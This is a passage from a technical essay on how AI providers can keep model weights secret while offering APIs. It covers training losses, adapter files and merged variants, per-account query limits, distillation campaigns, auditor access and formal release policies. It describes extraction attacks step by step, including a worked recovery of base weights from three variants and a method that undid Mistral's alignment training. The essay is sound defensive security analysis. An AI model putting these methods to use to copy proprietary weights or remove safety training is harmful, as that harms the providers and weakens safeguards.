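These services therefore offer only the first two releases in the table. Google also fine-tunes open models such as Llama 3.1, but anyone can already download their base weights, so there is no secret to protect.

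### The training loss is a log-probability

The training loss tells customers how well the model predicts their examples. As in distillation, it is an average over the n tokens of a text:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where each p is the probability the model gave to one of those tokens. If the toy model's training text contains "yes" and "no" once each, their log-probabilities of −0.408 and −1.408 give a loss of 0.908. If the text contains only "maybe", the loss is 2.408, which is that token's log-probability without the minus sign.

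The customer writes the training text and so decides which log-probabilities go into the average. OpenAI removed that choice from its inference endpoint in 2024, when it stopped logit bias from affecting the returned list of log-probabilities. A company that stops releasing information through one endpoint can still release it through another, especially if different teams run them.

A customer can also work out a single token's loss from two averages, as in the payroll example. If ten tokens have an average loss of 2.00, and adding one more raises the average to 2.10, the new token's loss is 11 × 2.10 − 10 × 2.00 = 3.10, which means the model gave it a probability of about 4.5%.

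OpenAI and Google report losses on the training data and on a separate validation file that the customer supplies. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also lists the number of tokens predicted and the share predicted correctly. The loss at the first training step describes the base model, because the weights have not yet changed, while later losses describe the variant as it develops.

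This is a slow way to recover the last layer. A layer with 100,000 rows of 4,096 numbers would take roughly 400 million separate log-probabilities. If a job reported one loss at each of 1,000 steps, the attacker would need about 400,000 jobs.

The loss reported by a fine-tuning service matters more when the company's inference endpoint returns only text, because a single loss could reveal a rare token's probability, which is very slow to measure by counting samples. Researchers have used such losses to guide attacks on a hosted model.

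A company could round the loss to two decimal places and report it only for at least 1,000 tokens. Customers would still see whether training was working, but someone who compared two averages to estimate a single token's log-probability could be off by up to about 10. A customer could get around this by filling the file with copies of one example, so the company would also need to remove duplicates.

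### What an adapter file gives away

A customer cannot run an adapter without the base model, so a company that keeps its base model secret has little reason to release an adapter. An adapter still contains information about the base model, because training fits it to the base model's outputs.

The clearest case is an adapter on the last layer after one step of plain gradient descent. If the toy model trains on the answer "yes", the step raises the score of "yes" in proportion to 0.335, which is one minus its probability, and lowers the scores of "no" and "maybe" in proportion to their probabilities, 0.245 and 0.090. Matrix B usually starts at zero, so each of its columns is now a multiple of (0.335, −0.245, −0.090). Anyone with the file can use the ratio of the last two numbers to calculate that the logits of "no" and "maybe" differ by 1. With a full-sized vocabulary, the file would reveal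 the gaps between the logits of all tokens except the one in the training example.

A normal adapter is much harder to read. It usually changes earlier layers, it combines updates from thousands of training steps, and common training methods rescale the update to each weight separately.

Releasing the adapter file together with the merged variant would be a serious mistake, because the recipient could subtract the adapter's update BA from the merged weights W′ = W + BA and obtain the base weights W exactly.

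### Recovering the base from three variants

Suppose a company keeps its base model secret but publishes several variants with their adapters merged in. In the simplest case each adapter has rank 1. Its change to W is u vᵀ, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number in the list u times the j-th number in the list v. The three published matrices are

W₁ = W + u₁v₁ᵀ
W₂ = W + u₂v₂ᵀ
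W₃ = W + u₃v₃ᵀ

Subtracting one variant's weights from another's removes the secret matrix: W₁ − W₂ = u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ. The columns of this difference lie in the plane of u₁ and u₂, and the columns of W₁ − W₃ lie in the plane of u₁ and u₃. The two planes meet in a line along u₁. The rows give the direction of v₁ in the same way.

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | (6, 3, 3) | (2, 5, 0) | (3, 4, 6) |
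| W₂ | (4, 1, 3) | (2, 6, 1) | (1, 3, 7) |
| W₃ | (5, 1, 4) | (3, 5, 1) | (1, 2, 6) |
| W₁ − W₂ | (2, 2, 0) | (0, −1, −1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| W₁ − W₃ | (1, 2, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) | (2, 2, 0) |

1. In every row (x, y, z) of W₁ − W₂, y = x + z. In every row of W₁ − W₃, x = y + z. Only multiples of (1, 1, 0) satisfy both equations, so v₁ points in that direction.
2. Read downwards, the columns of W₁ − W₂ satisfy z = x + y and those of W₁ − W₃ satisfy x = y + z. Only multiples of (1, 0, 1) satisfy both, which gives the direction of u₁.
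3. The first adapter is therefore some number c times the table with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The same method shows that the second is a multiple of the table with rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1).
4. The top left number of W₁ − W₂ is 2. The second adapter contributes nothing there, so c is 2.
5. Subtracting the first adapter from W₁ leaves the rows (4, 1, 3), (2, 5, 0) and (1, 2, 6), which are the secret matrix W.

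The method works when the three u's are linearly independent and so are the three v's. For adapters of rank r, the planes become spaces of 2r dimensions, and two of them meet in the r dimensions that belong to one adapter. The matrix needs at least 3r rows and 3r columns to fit three separate adapters, which is only 48 of each for rank 16. The single unknown c becomes an r × r table of unknowns, which the attacker still finds by solving linear equations.

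The next table shows how many unknown numbers remain in a secret 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, assuming the adapters do not overlap and the attacker knows the rank.

| Published variants | Unknowns left, rank 1 | Unknowns left, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| 1 | 8,191 | 130,816 |
| 2 | 2 | 512 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Two variants do not fully determine the base weights, because their difference can be split into two adapters in many ways. But a single variant already removes more than 99% of the unknowns. It is also a working model, so publishing it is safe only if the company is willing to give that model away and wants to protect just the exact base weights.

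### Tests on real variants

The first recovery of this kind on real models came from Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. Their method, Spectral DeTuning, approaches the answer by repeated approximation:

1. It averages the variants to get a first guess at the base.
2. It subtracts the guess from each variant and keeps the r strongest patterns in the result, found by singular value decomposition, as an estimate of that variant's adapter.
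3. It subtracts each estimated adapter from its variant, averages the results to get a better guess, and returns to step 2.

The method needs no training data and never runs the model. It recovered the language model Mistral-7B in under five minutes on a group of desktop graphics cards. All the base models were public, so the team could compare the recovered weights with the real ones.

| Base model | Variants used | Adapter rank | How many times closer to the base than a single variant |
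|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 16 | about 470,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | 32 | about 280,000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example conversations | 12 | 64 | about 8,000 |
| Mistral-7B, then trained on human preferences | 8 | 64 | about 1.2 million |

The last column compares typical errors per weight. The recovered Mistral also gave answers very similar to the original's, so the attack had largely undone the alignment training. The Stable Diffusion result is the most realistic, because Horwitz and colleagues downloaded the adapters from Civitai, a public site where users share them, and merged them into the model. They made the Mistral variants themselves, each from a random 80% of the same data. That overlap may be one reason they needed more than three variants, since any change that all the variants share looks like part of the base model.

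An attacker who doesn't know the adapters' ranks can narrow them down by comparing every pair of variants, because the rank of the difference between two variants is at most the sum of their adapters' ranks. This method gave the right ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations tested.

The method recovered almost nothing in one test with five ViT variants at rank 32. ViT's layers are 768 numbers wide, so three rank-32 adapters fit easily. The failure was therefore probably due to the search rather than to a lack of information in the released weights. Rounding might also protect a real release. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, and training on conversations typically changed Mistral's weights by only about 0.00005. The attack works only on adapters, and Horwitz and colleagues expect recovery to be hardest after full fine-tuning, which can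 change every weight.

They knew of no defence, and a company cannot take back variants that people have downloaded. But the attack can recover only the most recent model from which all the variants were made. If a company first gave its model safety training that changed all the weights, then made every public variant from the result, an attacker would recover the safety-trained model rather than the original. This would protect the original weights, but people who downloaded a variant could still try to remove its safeguards.

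### Hosted variants that share a last layer

When variants stay on the server, outsiders cannot subtract one variant's weights from another's, but the outputs may still show that the variants are related. If fine-tuning changed only earlier layers, two variants share a last layer, so their logits have the same fingerprint.

An auditor could check whether two variants share a last layer by collecting full lists of logits from both models in one table and finding its rank. In a toy model with four tokens and hidden states of two numbers, the rank is 2 if the variants share the layer, 3 if one of them has a rank-1 adapter on it, and 4 if the layers are unrelated. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers and an adapter of rank 16, the ranks are 4,096, 4,112 and 8,192.

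Finlayson and colleagues proposed a more detailed test that splits the two sets of logits into a common last layer and a low-rank change, but left finding an efficient algorithm to later work. Counting the rank is simpler, though rounding errors could hide a small adapter.

A match is strong evidence of common ancestry, since two models trained separately would almost never have the same fingerprint, but a mismatch proves little because fine-tuning can change the fingerprint. Ancestry is easier to test when the weights are public. Horwitz and colleagues added a variant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set made from version 1.5, and it stood out because the difference between its weights and those of each other model had full rank.

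The rank test, like the ellipse test, does not work with capped lists. But if a company returned fuller lists, an attacker could combine answers from the base model and all its variants to recover the layer they share, so a separate query limit for each variant would give little protection.

### Why a policy has to count variants

A policy might let the company publish any variant whose adapter has a rank of 16 or less. Each release would comply, yet the third, together with the first two, could reveal the base model's weights exactly. The "what" part of the policy therefore has to cover the whole set of published variants, along with any adapter files.

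"Where" matters because the loss leaves through the training service, which a policy written for the inference endpoint would not cover. "Who" matters because customers choose the training data and often the adapter's size, and could order several variants if the company sold downloads. "When" matters because the count can never return to zero while the base remains secret.

The count also has to cover all recipients together, because three customers with one variant each could recover the base by sharing their files.

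## Different outputs for different people and times

A company can release different outputs to different people and at different times. It could give log-probabilities only to customers it has identified, let auditors see hidden states, or publish a model's weights once it has stopped selling the model. Providers and governments already make rules of this kind, though often for reasons other than protecting weights.

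### Who gets what

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would need a government-issued ID to use certain future models, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*. A reply on OpenAI's developer forum, in *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, gave the o3 and o4 models and summaries of reasoning as examples of what the ID check unlocked. In *O3 model fails to work and requires verification*, Denis_Pronto got an error when trying to stream o3's answer (receive it piece by piece as the model writes it). The smaller o3-mini worked without the check.

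OpenAI now asks for proof of identity, business records or both, according to its *API Organization Verification*. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and approval for one product may not cover another. Customers who fail the check keep the access they already had.

Anthropic restricts access by region. It does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. If an account shows signs of reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, Anthropic can demand proof of identity and ban the account if the user provides none. In April 2026, Anthropic set a much tighter limit on Claude Mythos Preview because it was worried about the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software.

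| Arrangement | Who decides | Who receives | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's verification | OpenAI | Organisations that pass the check | Certain models and features, including reasoning summaries in 2025 |
| Anthropic's regional limits | Anthropic | Customers in supported countries, except subsidiaries of Chinese companies | All Claude outputs |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Organisations that Anthropic selected | All outputs of that model |

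The tightest limit, giving a model only to a short list of recipients, seems to have worked best against copying. In September, Anthropic reported that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, while seven Chinese laboratories had targeted its generally available models. A company can check a short list of recipients by hand, but it can't do that for a model it sells to millions of people.

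### Is an answer an export?

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The company understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

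A rule about who may receive an output can only be as precise as the operator's information about its customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the export controls China's commerce ministry proposed on October 16 cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exclude access through APIs, websites, apps and online software services. The exclusion applies even when the service uses a controlled model, according to an account affiliated with Chinese state television cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). A company could therefore sell a restricted model's answers worldwide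 from a server in China, but would come under the controls if it moved the weights to a server in another country.

Licensing would be simplified for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Exporters must register certain transfers while the draft is pending. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

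The Chinese draft fits the evidence on parameter recovery, since nobody has recovered a production model's full weights through an API. But it would not stop foreign customers from copying a model's behaviour. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed going further by limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models.

### Why auditors ask for more than text

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send queries and read answers will miss problems. Log-probabilities, as described earlier, let an auditor calculate the risk of a failure too rare to show up in samples. Deeper access allows other tests:

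- With hidden states, an auditor can train a small classifier to look for information that the model has but leaves out of its answers.
- With gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output, an auditor can search for harmful prompts systematically instead of by trial and error.
- With fine-tuning, an auditor can check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse. A model that refuses 10,000 requests might comply after a little more training.

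*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines what outside researchers need and recommends special research APIs. Structured access lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them a copy.

The security objection is that such access can reveal the weights the company wants to protect. An auditor with full logits and hidden states could solve for the whole last layer. A thief could still steal the data from an honest auditor. Some applicants for research access may not be researchers. Anthropic found that people creating fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and startups, so it tightened its checks on all three.

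Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. Auditors could run their tests through an interface without receiving the weights, work at a secure site, and sign contracts that make them liable for leaks.

A company could also run the auditor's test on its own machines and return only the score. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each contains 65,536 bits, while a score between 0 and 100 with two decimal places contains about 13. Even if a dishonest auditor wrote every test to read out part of a weight, copying a model with a billion 16-bit weights would take more than 3,000 years at 1,000 scores a day. The auditor could still learn a short secret, such as the size of the hidden state, from a single score.

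Returning only scores makes exploratory work harder, because researchers often don't know what to measure until they have looked at the data. The company also has an interest in keeping critical auditors out. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers can judge how much to rely on an audit that finds no problems.

### How a per-account limit fails

Suppose an API allows each account 1,000 queries a day and still offers logit bias. An attacker could use the slow method that OpenAI's 2024 change did not block, which takes about 3.7 queries per logit. To recover a last layer with 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns, up to the unknown matrix G, the attacker needs the logits of 100,000 tokens on each of 4,096 prompts, which takes about 1.5 billion queries.

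One account would need more than 4,000 years. But 20,000 accounts could send 20 million queries a day and finish in 76 days without any of them breaking the limit. One reseller in the February 2026 campaigns ran about that many accounts at once.

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in September would also have stayed within a limit of 1,000, on average.

| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
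|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million on the busiest day | about 860 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 in 10 days | about 6 |

Moonshot's traffic looked ordinary partly because real customers had written the requests. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, passed off the answers as output from its Kimi model, and saved some of the exchanges for training.

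After Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to bans, it quickly moved to a second pool and continued its campaign. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so even a provider that recognises a network of accounts may not know who is using it.

A copier can avoid identity checks by buying answers that somebody else requested, as SenseTime did. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect conversations from the shell company's users. A provider can forbid resale in its contracts, but a customer can copy text without leaving a trace on the provider's server.

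### Limiting the total

A limit on everything the server releases would stop pooling, but it would also stop the business. A million honest customers sending 100 queries a day would use up 1.5 billion queries in 15 days. The limit has to apply to each group of cooperating customers instead, and that takes a lot of information:

- The provider has to link accounts to the people who control them, despite false identities and API keys stolen from legitimate companies.
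- It has to count queries that arrive through other companies' cloud platforms. CyberScoop reports that the US agencies' advisory of September 2026 describes requests spread across different accounts and platforms.
- To limit distillation, it may also need to know what the copier got from competitors. According to MeriTalk, the same advisory lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets, and one student model can learn from all of them.

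Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other laboratories and cloud providers, which helps with the last two problems. None of these measures would count transcripts bought from a reseller.

Identity checks make pooling harder. Under OpenAI's current rule, 20,000 verified accounts require 20,000 people with acceptable documents. An earlier rule apparently let someone reuse an ID after 90 days, so about 5,000 people could have verified 20,000 accounts over a year. The checks can also block honest customers. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, murillobrand had verified a personal account and then could not verify the business account that needed the newest models.

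An imperfect limit can still slow copying, because a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains, as Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* notes.

A strict total is more realistic for outputs that only a few people need. Suppose a company lets ten auditors each collect 1,000 full lists of logits from a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers. No single auditor has enough lists to recover the last layer, but any five together do. If all ten share a total of 1,000, each gets 100 lists, and about three quarters of the layer's dimensions stay hidden even if they pool everything. The company has to keep a running count for as long as it uses the layer, without resetting it when an auditor is replaced.

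### Waiting before a release

Some companies publish a model's weights after they have moved on to a better one. In March 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI published the 314 billion weights of Grok-1, and it announced Grok-1.5 later that month. In August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk described as the company's best model of the previous year.

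Delaying the release of weights makes them less valuable to a competitor, although they still reveal just as much. The company has to judge when that value is low enough, because it cannot take the files back. A licence can forbid certain uses, but people who ignore it still have the weights. The exemption for public technology in China's draft reflects the same fact.

Customers also keep the answers they receive, but a provider can make some of those answers less useful by changing the model. In the example above, an attacker with 20,000 accounts needs 76 days to recover a last layer. If the provider switched to an independently trained model every 60 days, the attacker would never finish. This protects the weights, but the old answers remain good data for training a copy of the model's behaviour. Switching models also fails if the new model keeps the old last layer.

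### What an old model reveals about its descendants

Companies often build a new model by training an old one further. Whether publishing the old weights endangers the new ones depends on how much the further training changed the weights.

If the company trained the new model from new random weights, the old weights give an attacker no direct equations for the new ones. The old weights may still reveal design choices that the two models share.

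If the new model is the old one with an adapter, publishing the old model reveals all of the new model's weights except the adapter's. Any layer that training didn't change is revealed exactly, without the uncertainty about G that protected OpenAI's last layers in 2024.

A changed last layer is also easy to recover if the earlier layers stayed the same, because the attacker can run those layers at home. Suppose the toy company publishes its old model, then changes only the "maybe" row of the last layer in the new one. The attacker computes the hidden states (1, 1) and (2, 1) from the published weights. The API's log-probabilities show that "maybe" now scores 1.5 below "yes" on both prompts. The logits of "yes" are still 2 and 3, so those of "maybe" must be 0.5 and 1.5. If the new row is (a, b), then

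a + b = 0.5
2a + b = 1.5

which gives (1, −0.5). Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues copied text classifiers built on the public model BERT in much the same way. By publishing an ancestor, a company can put its own language model in the position of those classifiers.

Full retraining offers more protection because every weight may have changed, but if the changes were small, the old values are still good guesses. Suppose a company stores each weight in 16 bits, and further training moved a weight by at most five representable values up or down. Only 11 values are then possible, so the attacker's uncertainty about that weight falls from as much as 16 bits to at most 3.5. Finding the right combination for billions of weights could still be infeasible.

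Publishing an old model's weights makes it easier to copy the behaviour of a newer model trained from it, since a copier can start from the old weights and teach only what has changed. The student models in the maths experiment by Nie and colleagues had this advantage because they started from their teacher's base model. A company that wants to protect its current model should therefore not publish an old model until it has also retired every model trained from it.

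## The cases compared, and a policy written out

Customers can combine everything a company releases, so the company needs one policy that covers all its outputs.

### What each output gives away

| Output | What it reveals about the weights | What stays hidden | Known cost of extraction | Help to copiers | Value to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities with logit bias (before March 2024) | Size of the hidden state; last layer, up to the matrix G | G and the earlier layers | $4 for ada's last layer, $12 for babbage's | High, once a copier has full lists | Classification with any labels |
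| Up to 20 log-probabilities, unaffected by bias | Number format of the logits | The last layer, against all known attacks | One response | Small on maths, larger on code | Confidence scores, audits, noticing changes |
| Text | Rough probabilities of tokens | All weights of production models so far | 9,900 samples to estimate a probability of 0.01 to within 10% | Very high | The main product |
| Reasoning summary and encrypted block | No more per token than text | The exact trace, if nobody gets a model to repeat it | About 500 prompts per trace from GPT-6.2 Astra, at OpenAI's test rate | High, even from summaries | Checking and continuing an agent's work |
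| Embeddings from a separate model | Nothing known about the text model | The weights of both models | Under $300 to copy the embedding model | High for the embedding model only | Search and classification |
| The text model's hidden states, with capped log-probabilities | The last layer, without the uncertainty about G | The earlier layers | About 22 million lists (estimate) | Probably high | Search, audits |
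| Training loss of a hosted variant | Average log-probabilities of text the customer chose | Most of the last layer, in practice | About 400,000 jobs for a last layer (estimate) | Small | Seeing whether training works |
| Downloads of variants with merged adapters | Nearly everything from one variant, the exact base from several | Nothing, after enough variants | Under five minutes for Mistral-7B | Complete, since the variant is a working model | Running the model privately |

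Text reveals very little about the weights, but it is the best material that most APIs offer for training a copy of the model. The outputs that reveal most about the weights therefore aren't necessarily the most useful for copying.

### How restrictions come undone

Two releases that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of the one-time pad, a random key as long as the message it encrypts. The key and the encrypted message each look random, but anyone with both can read the original message. Similarly, anyone with an adapter file and the merged model can subtract the adapter's update to recover the base weights.

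A company with ten features has 45 pairs to check and 120 sets of three. Checking pairs isn't always enough, since it can take three variants to determine a base model exactly.

Narrowing an output often makes extraction harder without removing the information. For example, OpenAI's 2024 change to logit bias slowed the extraction of logits but did not prevent it. Some restrictions do remove information, such as a top_p cut-off that customers cannot change.

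A restriction on one component also fails if another component releases the same information. A fine-tuning service can report losses that reveal log-probabilities the text endpoint withholds. Cheaper models could read out the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones.

### Solving for weights and learning from examples

The attacks on last layers and base models solve linear equations, so a company can calculate how much data an attacker needs. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, 4,096 independent lists of logits determine the last layer up to G, and further lists add no information about it.

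Copying has no such finishing point. More examples usually make the student a little better, and it may still differ from the teacher on unusual inputs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) credits Jagielski and colleagues with separating the aim of matching a model on natural inputs from the aim of matching it even on inputs chosen to cause errors. Distillers mostly need only to match the model on natural inputs.

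Closely matching a teacher's probabilities may not transfer its skills. Nie and colleagues trained some students on ordinary Wikipedia text instead of maths questions. A student given the maths teacher's full logits closed 97% of the gap to the teacher's probabilities on that text, but only 15% of the gap in maths scores. Another student, trained on capped lists, ended further from the teacher's probabilities than a student that had never seen the teacher. It still closed 28% of the gap in maths scores, perhaps because it often learned the teacher's first choice of token but got the rare tokens wrong.

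A company can therefore calculate a limit on full lists of logits, but to set a limit on text it will always have to judge how much copying it can tolerate.

### A sample policy

Suppose a company serves a model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states. Its policy might start with a table of permitted releases, which are known as escape hatches in delimited release. The numbers are only examples.

| Endpoint | What may leave | Who may receive it | Limit |
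|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sampled tokens and the number of tokens billed; customers may set the temperature up to 1, but no cut-off or logit bias | Any customer | 1 million answers a month |
| Log-probabilities | The 20 highest for each token of the answer, from the original logits, with slight noise that stays the same if the prompt is repeated | Verified organisations | Part of the text limit |
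| Reasoning | A summary, and an encrypted block that works only with the same conversation, account and model | Verified organisations | Part of the text limit |
| Embeddings | Vectors from a separate model that was not trained from the text model | Any customer | 10 million texts a month |
| Fine-tuning | Access to a hosted variant, under the same rules as the base model; the average loss over at least 1,000 tokens without repeated examples, to two decimal places | Verified organisations | 20 jobs a month |
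| Audit | Full lists of logits | Named auditors | 1,000 lists in total |

Four general clauses follow:

1. Anything that depends on the weights leaves the server only through the response filter.
2. Monthly limits apply to each organisation across all its accounts. The audit limit covers all auditors together, for as long as any model uses the same last layer.
3. The company does not publish the weights of this model or its variants until it has retired every model trained from them.
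4. The server complies if its outputs reveal nothing about the weights beyond the items in the table.

The table includes the number of tokens billed because that number also depends on the weights. Leaving out logit bias blocks the slow method of recovering the logits.

The recipients will change. In *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, Askarov and Chong (2012) study systems whose rules change as users join and leave, and judge security by what an observer learns under the rules in force at the time. By that standard, an auditor who leaves may keep the lists already received but must receive no more. Clause 2 also prevents the total from resetting when a replacement joins.

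### Testing the policy against the four principles

The policy meets semantic consistency because it describes outputs and the route they take, so engineers can replace the code behind the filter with an exact equivalent. Faster matrix multiplication code often changes the last digits of the logits. When it does, it is not an exact equivalent, and the company should check the server again.

Conservativity depends on the wording of clause 1. If the company deletes every row of the table, nothing that depends on the weights may leave the server, which is noninterference. If clause 1 said that *everything* must pass through the filter, a fixed error message from another component would violate the policy even though it reveals nothing about the weights.

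The policy also satisfies monotonicity, since adding a row never makes a compliant server break the rules. An either-or rule could violate it, such as one that let customers download an adapter file or the merged variant but never both. If that rule simply counted downloads, releasing an empty adapter file alongside a merged variant would break it, although the empty file reveals nothing. Sabelfeld and Sands describe the same problem with a rule that allows the release of a one-time pad or the encrypted secret, but not both.

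Clause 4 fails non-occlusion. Suppose a bug makes the text endpoint attach the full list of logits to every answer. The server still complies with clause 4, because full lists of logits appear in the table's row for auditors. The limit of 1,000 doesn't help if the company counts only what the audit endpoint sends. The server would pass even if the company had switched the audit endpoint off, just as Sabelfeld and Sands's example passes because of a permitted release in code that never runs.

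A better version would be:

4. Through each endpoint, a recipient receives nothing that depends on the weights except the items listed for that endpoint and recipient, from the time the connection opens until it closes.

The last part guards against what Sabelfeld and Sands call a trailing attack, which exploits a definition that stops checking after the last permitted release. For example, it covers a diagnostic record that a server might send after streaming its answer token by token.

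Changing "reveal" to "receives" closes another gap. The old wording would allow the server to send the reasoning in plain text, because an encrypted block determines the reasoning inside it and the plain text therefore reveals nothing more than the block does. The new wording forbids the plain text because the table doesn't list it.

### What a machine-checked proof could establish

A company could try to prove that its software follows clauses 1 and 4. Banerjee, Naumann and Rosenberg, in *Expressive Declassification Policies and Modular Static Enforcement*, give a suitable guarantee that an attacker's knowledge grows only at explicit declassification steps and only within the limits of the policy. The definition in *Assuming You Knew* allows the observer to know the program and choose the public inputs, so a proof of this kind would hold even if customers had read the server's code, as long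 as they did not have the weights.

For a text-only endpoint, the theorem would be that only the output of the sampler, the component that draws the tokens, leaves the server. Engineers could prove it on a mathematical model of the server by replacing the tokens with arbitrary ones, as in the hardware check described earlier. *Assume but Verify* (2023) reports that earlier researchers used this kind of replacement to verify declassification in a hypervisor, a program that isolates virtual machines sharing a computer. The hypervisor had about 3,800 lines of code, and the researchers checked the proof with Coq, now called Rocq.

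A complete model server is probably far larger than that. To keep the proof manageable, the company could run the model in a virtual machine connected only to the response filter. The proof would then need to cover the filter and the hypervisor, but not the code that runs the model. It would still depend on the hardware working as described, and it would not cover timing unless the mathematical model included it.

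No such proof would show that the sampler's output is harmless. The APIs that OpenAI and Google offered before March 2024 could have passed a similar test, because the attackers collected log-probabilities that the companies had meant to release. Text helps people copy a model, so no proof can rule that out. Proving that customers cannot recover the weights from text would require a theorem that nobody has yet, about how hard language models are to reconstruct.

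### Tracking what a customer could have learned

Another way to enforce a policy is to track what each customer could have worked out so far and refuse any query that would reveal too much. Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies*, built such a system for personal data. In their example, a user, Bob, doesn't want an advertiser to have more than a 20% chance of guessing his birthday. His software stores the probabilities that the advertiser could assign to each date and updates them after each answer.

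Suppose the advertiser asks on day 260 of the year whether Bob's birthday falls within seven days, counting that day. The answer is no, which leaves 358 possible dates. The next day, the advertiser asks again. A yes would now mean that Bob's birthday is day 267, the only date in the new range that the first answer had not ruled out. If the software refuses to answer only when Bob's birthday is day 267, the refusal reveals the date.

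The software therefore has to refuse the second query whatever Bob's birthday is, because the answer would reveal too much for at least one possible birthday. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) had earlier introduced a way to audit database queries in which refusals provably reveal nothing.

Agreeing to answer can also leak information. Mardziel and colleagues describe a website operator who considers each birth year from 1971 to 1990 3% likely and each from 1951 to 1970 2% likely. Bob was born in 1965 and has set a 5% limit on how likely the operator can consider his real birth year. The operator asks whether that year is even. After the answer "no", each odd year after 1970 is 6% likely and each earlier odd year is 4% likely. If the software protecting Bob's data checks only his real year, it finds 4% and answers. But the operator can reason that the software would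 have refused if Bob had been born after 1970. That leaves the ten odd years from 1951 to 1969 at 10% each, twice Bob's limit.

*Anosy* (Guria, Vazou and colleagues, 2022) added machine-checked proofs that the record is safe. Its example is a person's location on a grid of 400 by 400 points, where distance is measured in steps along the grid. If the person is within 100 steps of both (200, 200) and (400, 200), the only possible location is (300, 200). The policy requires more than 100 locations to remain possible, so the system refuses the second question whatever the answer would be.

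The system saves computation by keeping a simplified set of possible locations that is never larger than the real one. This is safe, but it makes the system refuse sooner than necessary. In 20 trials of up to 50 questions each, it never answered more than 14 questions before stopping.

These methods are far from handling a language model. Guria and colleagues tested secrets made up of two to four whole numbers. In Mardziel and colleagues' tests, checking one advertising query about four personal details took between two and a half minutes and more than an hour and a half, depending on the settings. A model has billions of weights, and except in special cases, nobody knows how to describe the set of weights that are consistent with the answers a customer has received.

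Full lists of logits are one of those cases, because each list reveals at most one new dimension of the last layer. The audit limit of 1,000 lists is therefore a simple form of knowledge tracking. The server could allow more lists by counting only those that reveal a new dimension, but then a refusal would reveal something about the next hidden state to the auditor. A plain count doesn't depend on the weights, so refusals based on it reveal nothing about them.

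Tracking also has trouble with customers who cooperate. Mardziel and colleagues give the example of one company that learns Bob's birthday and another that learns his birth year. A system could treat all customers as one person, but it would then refuse many harmless questions, and Mardziel and colleagues leave the problem open.

A provider can more easily watch for suspicious patterns of use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats copying as a traffic-monitoring problem, since a sign too weak to notice in one query can become clear over many. Monitoring can catch a copier, but it doesn't measure what the copier has learned, and a patient copier may look like an ordinary customer.

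### Text alone, or log-probabilities as well

The sample policy offers log-probabilities to verified organisations. A stricter company might refuse, arguing that every extra output adds a risk that nobody can calculate. OpenAI and Google offered log-probabilities and logit bias, which looked like ordinary features until people worked out how to combine them. Customers also keep the log-probabilities they have collected, so someone who finds a better attack could apply it to old data from a model still in use.

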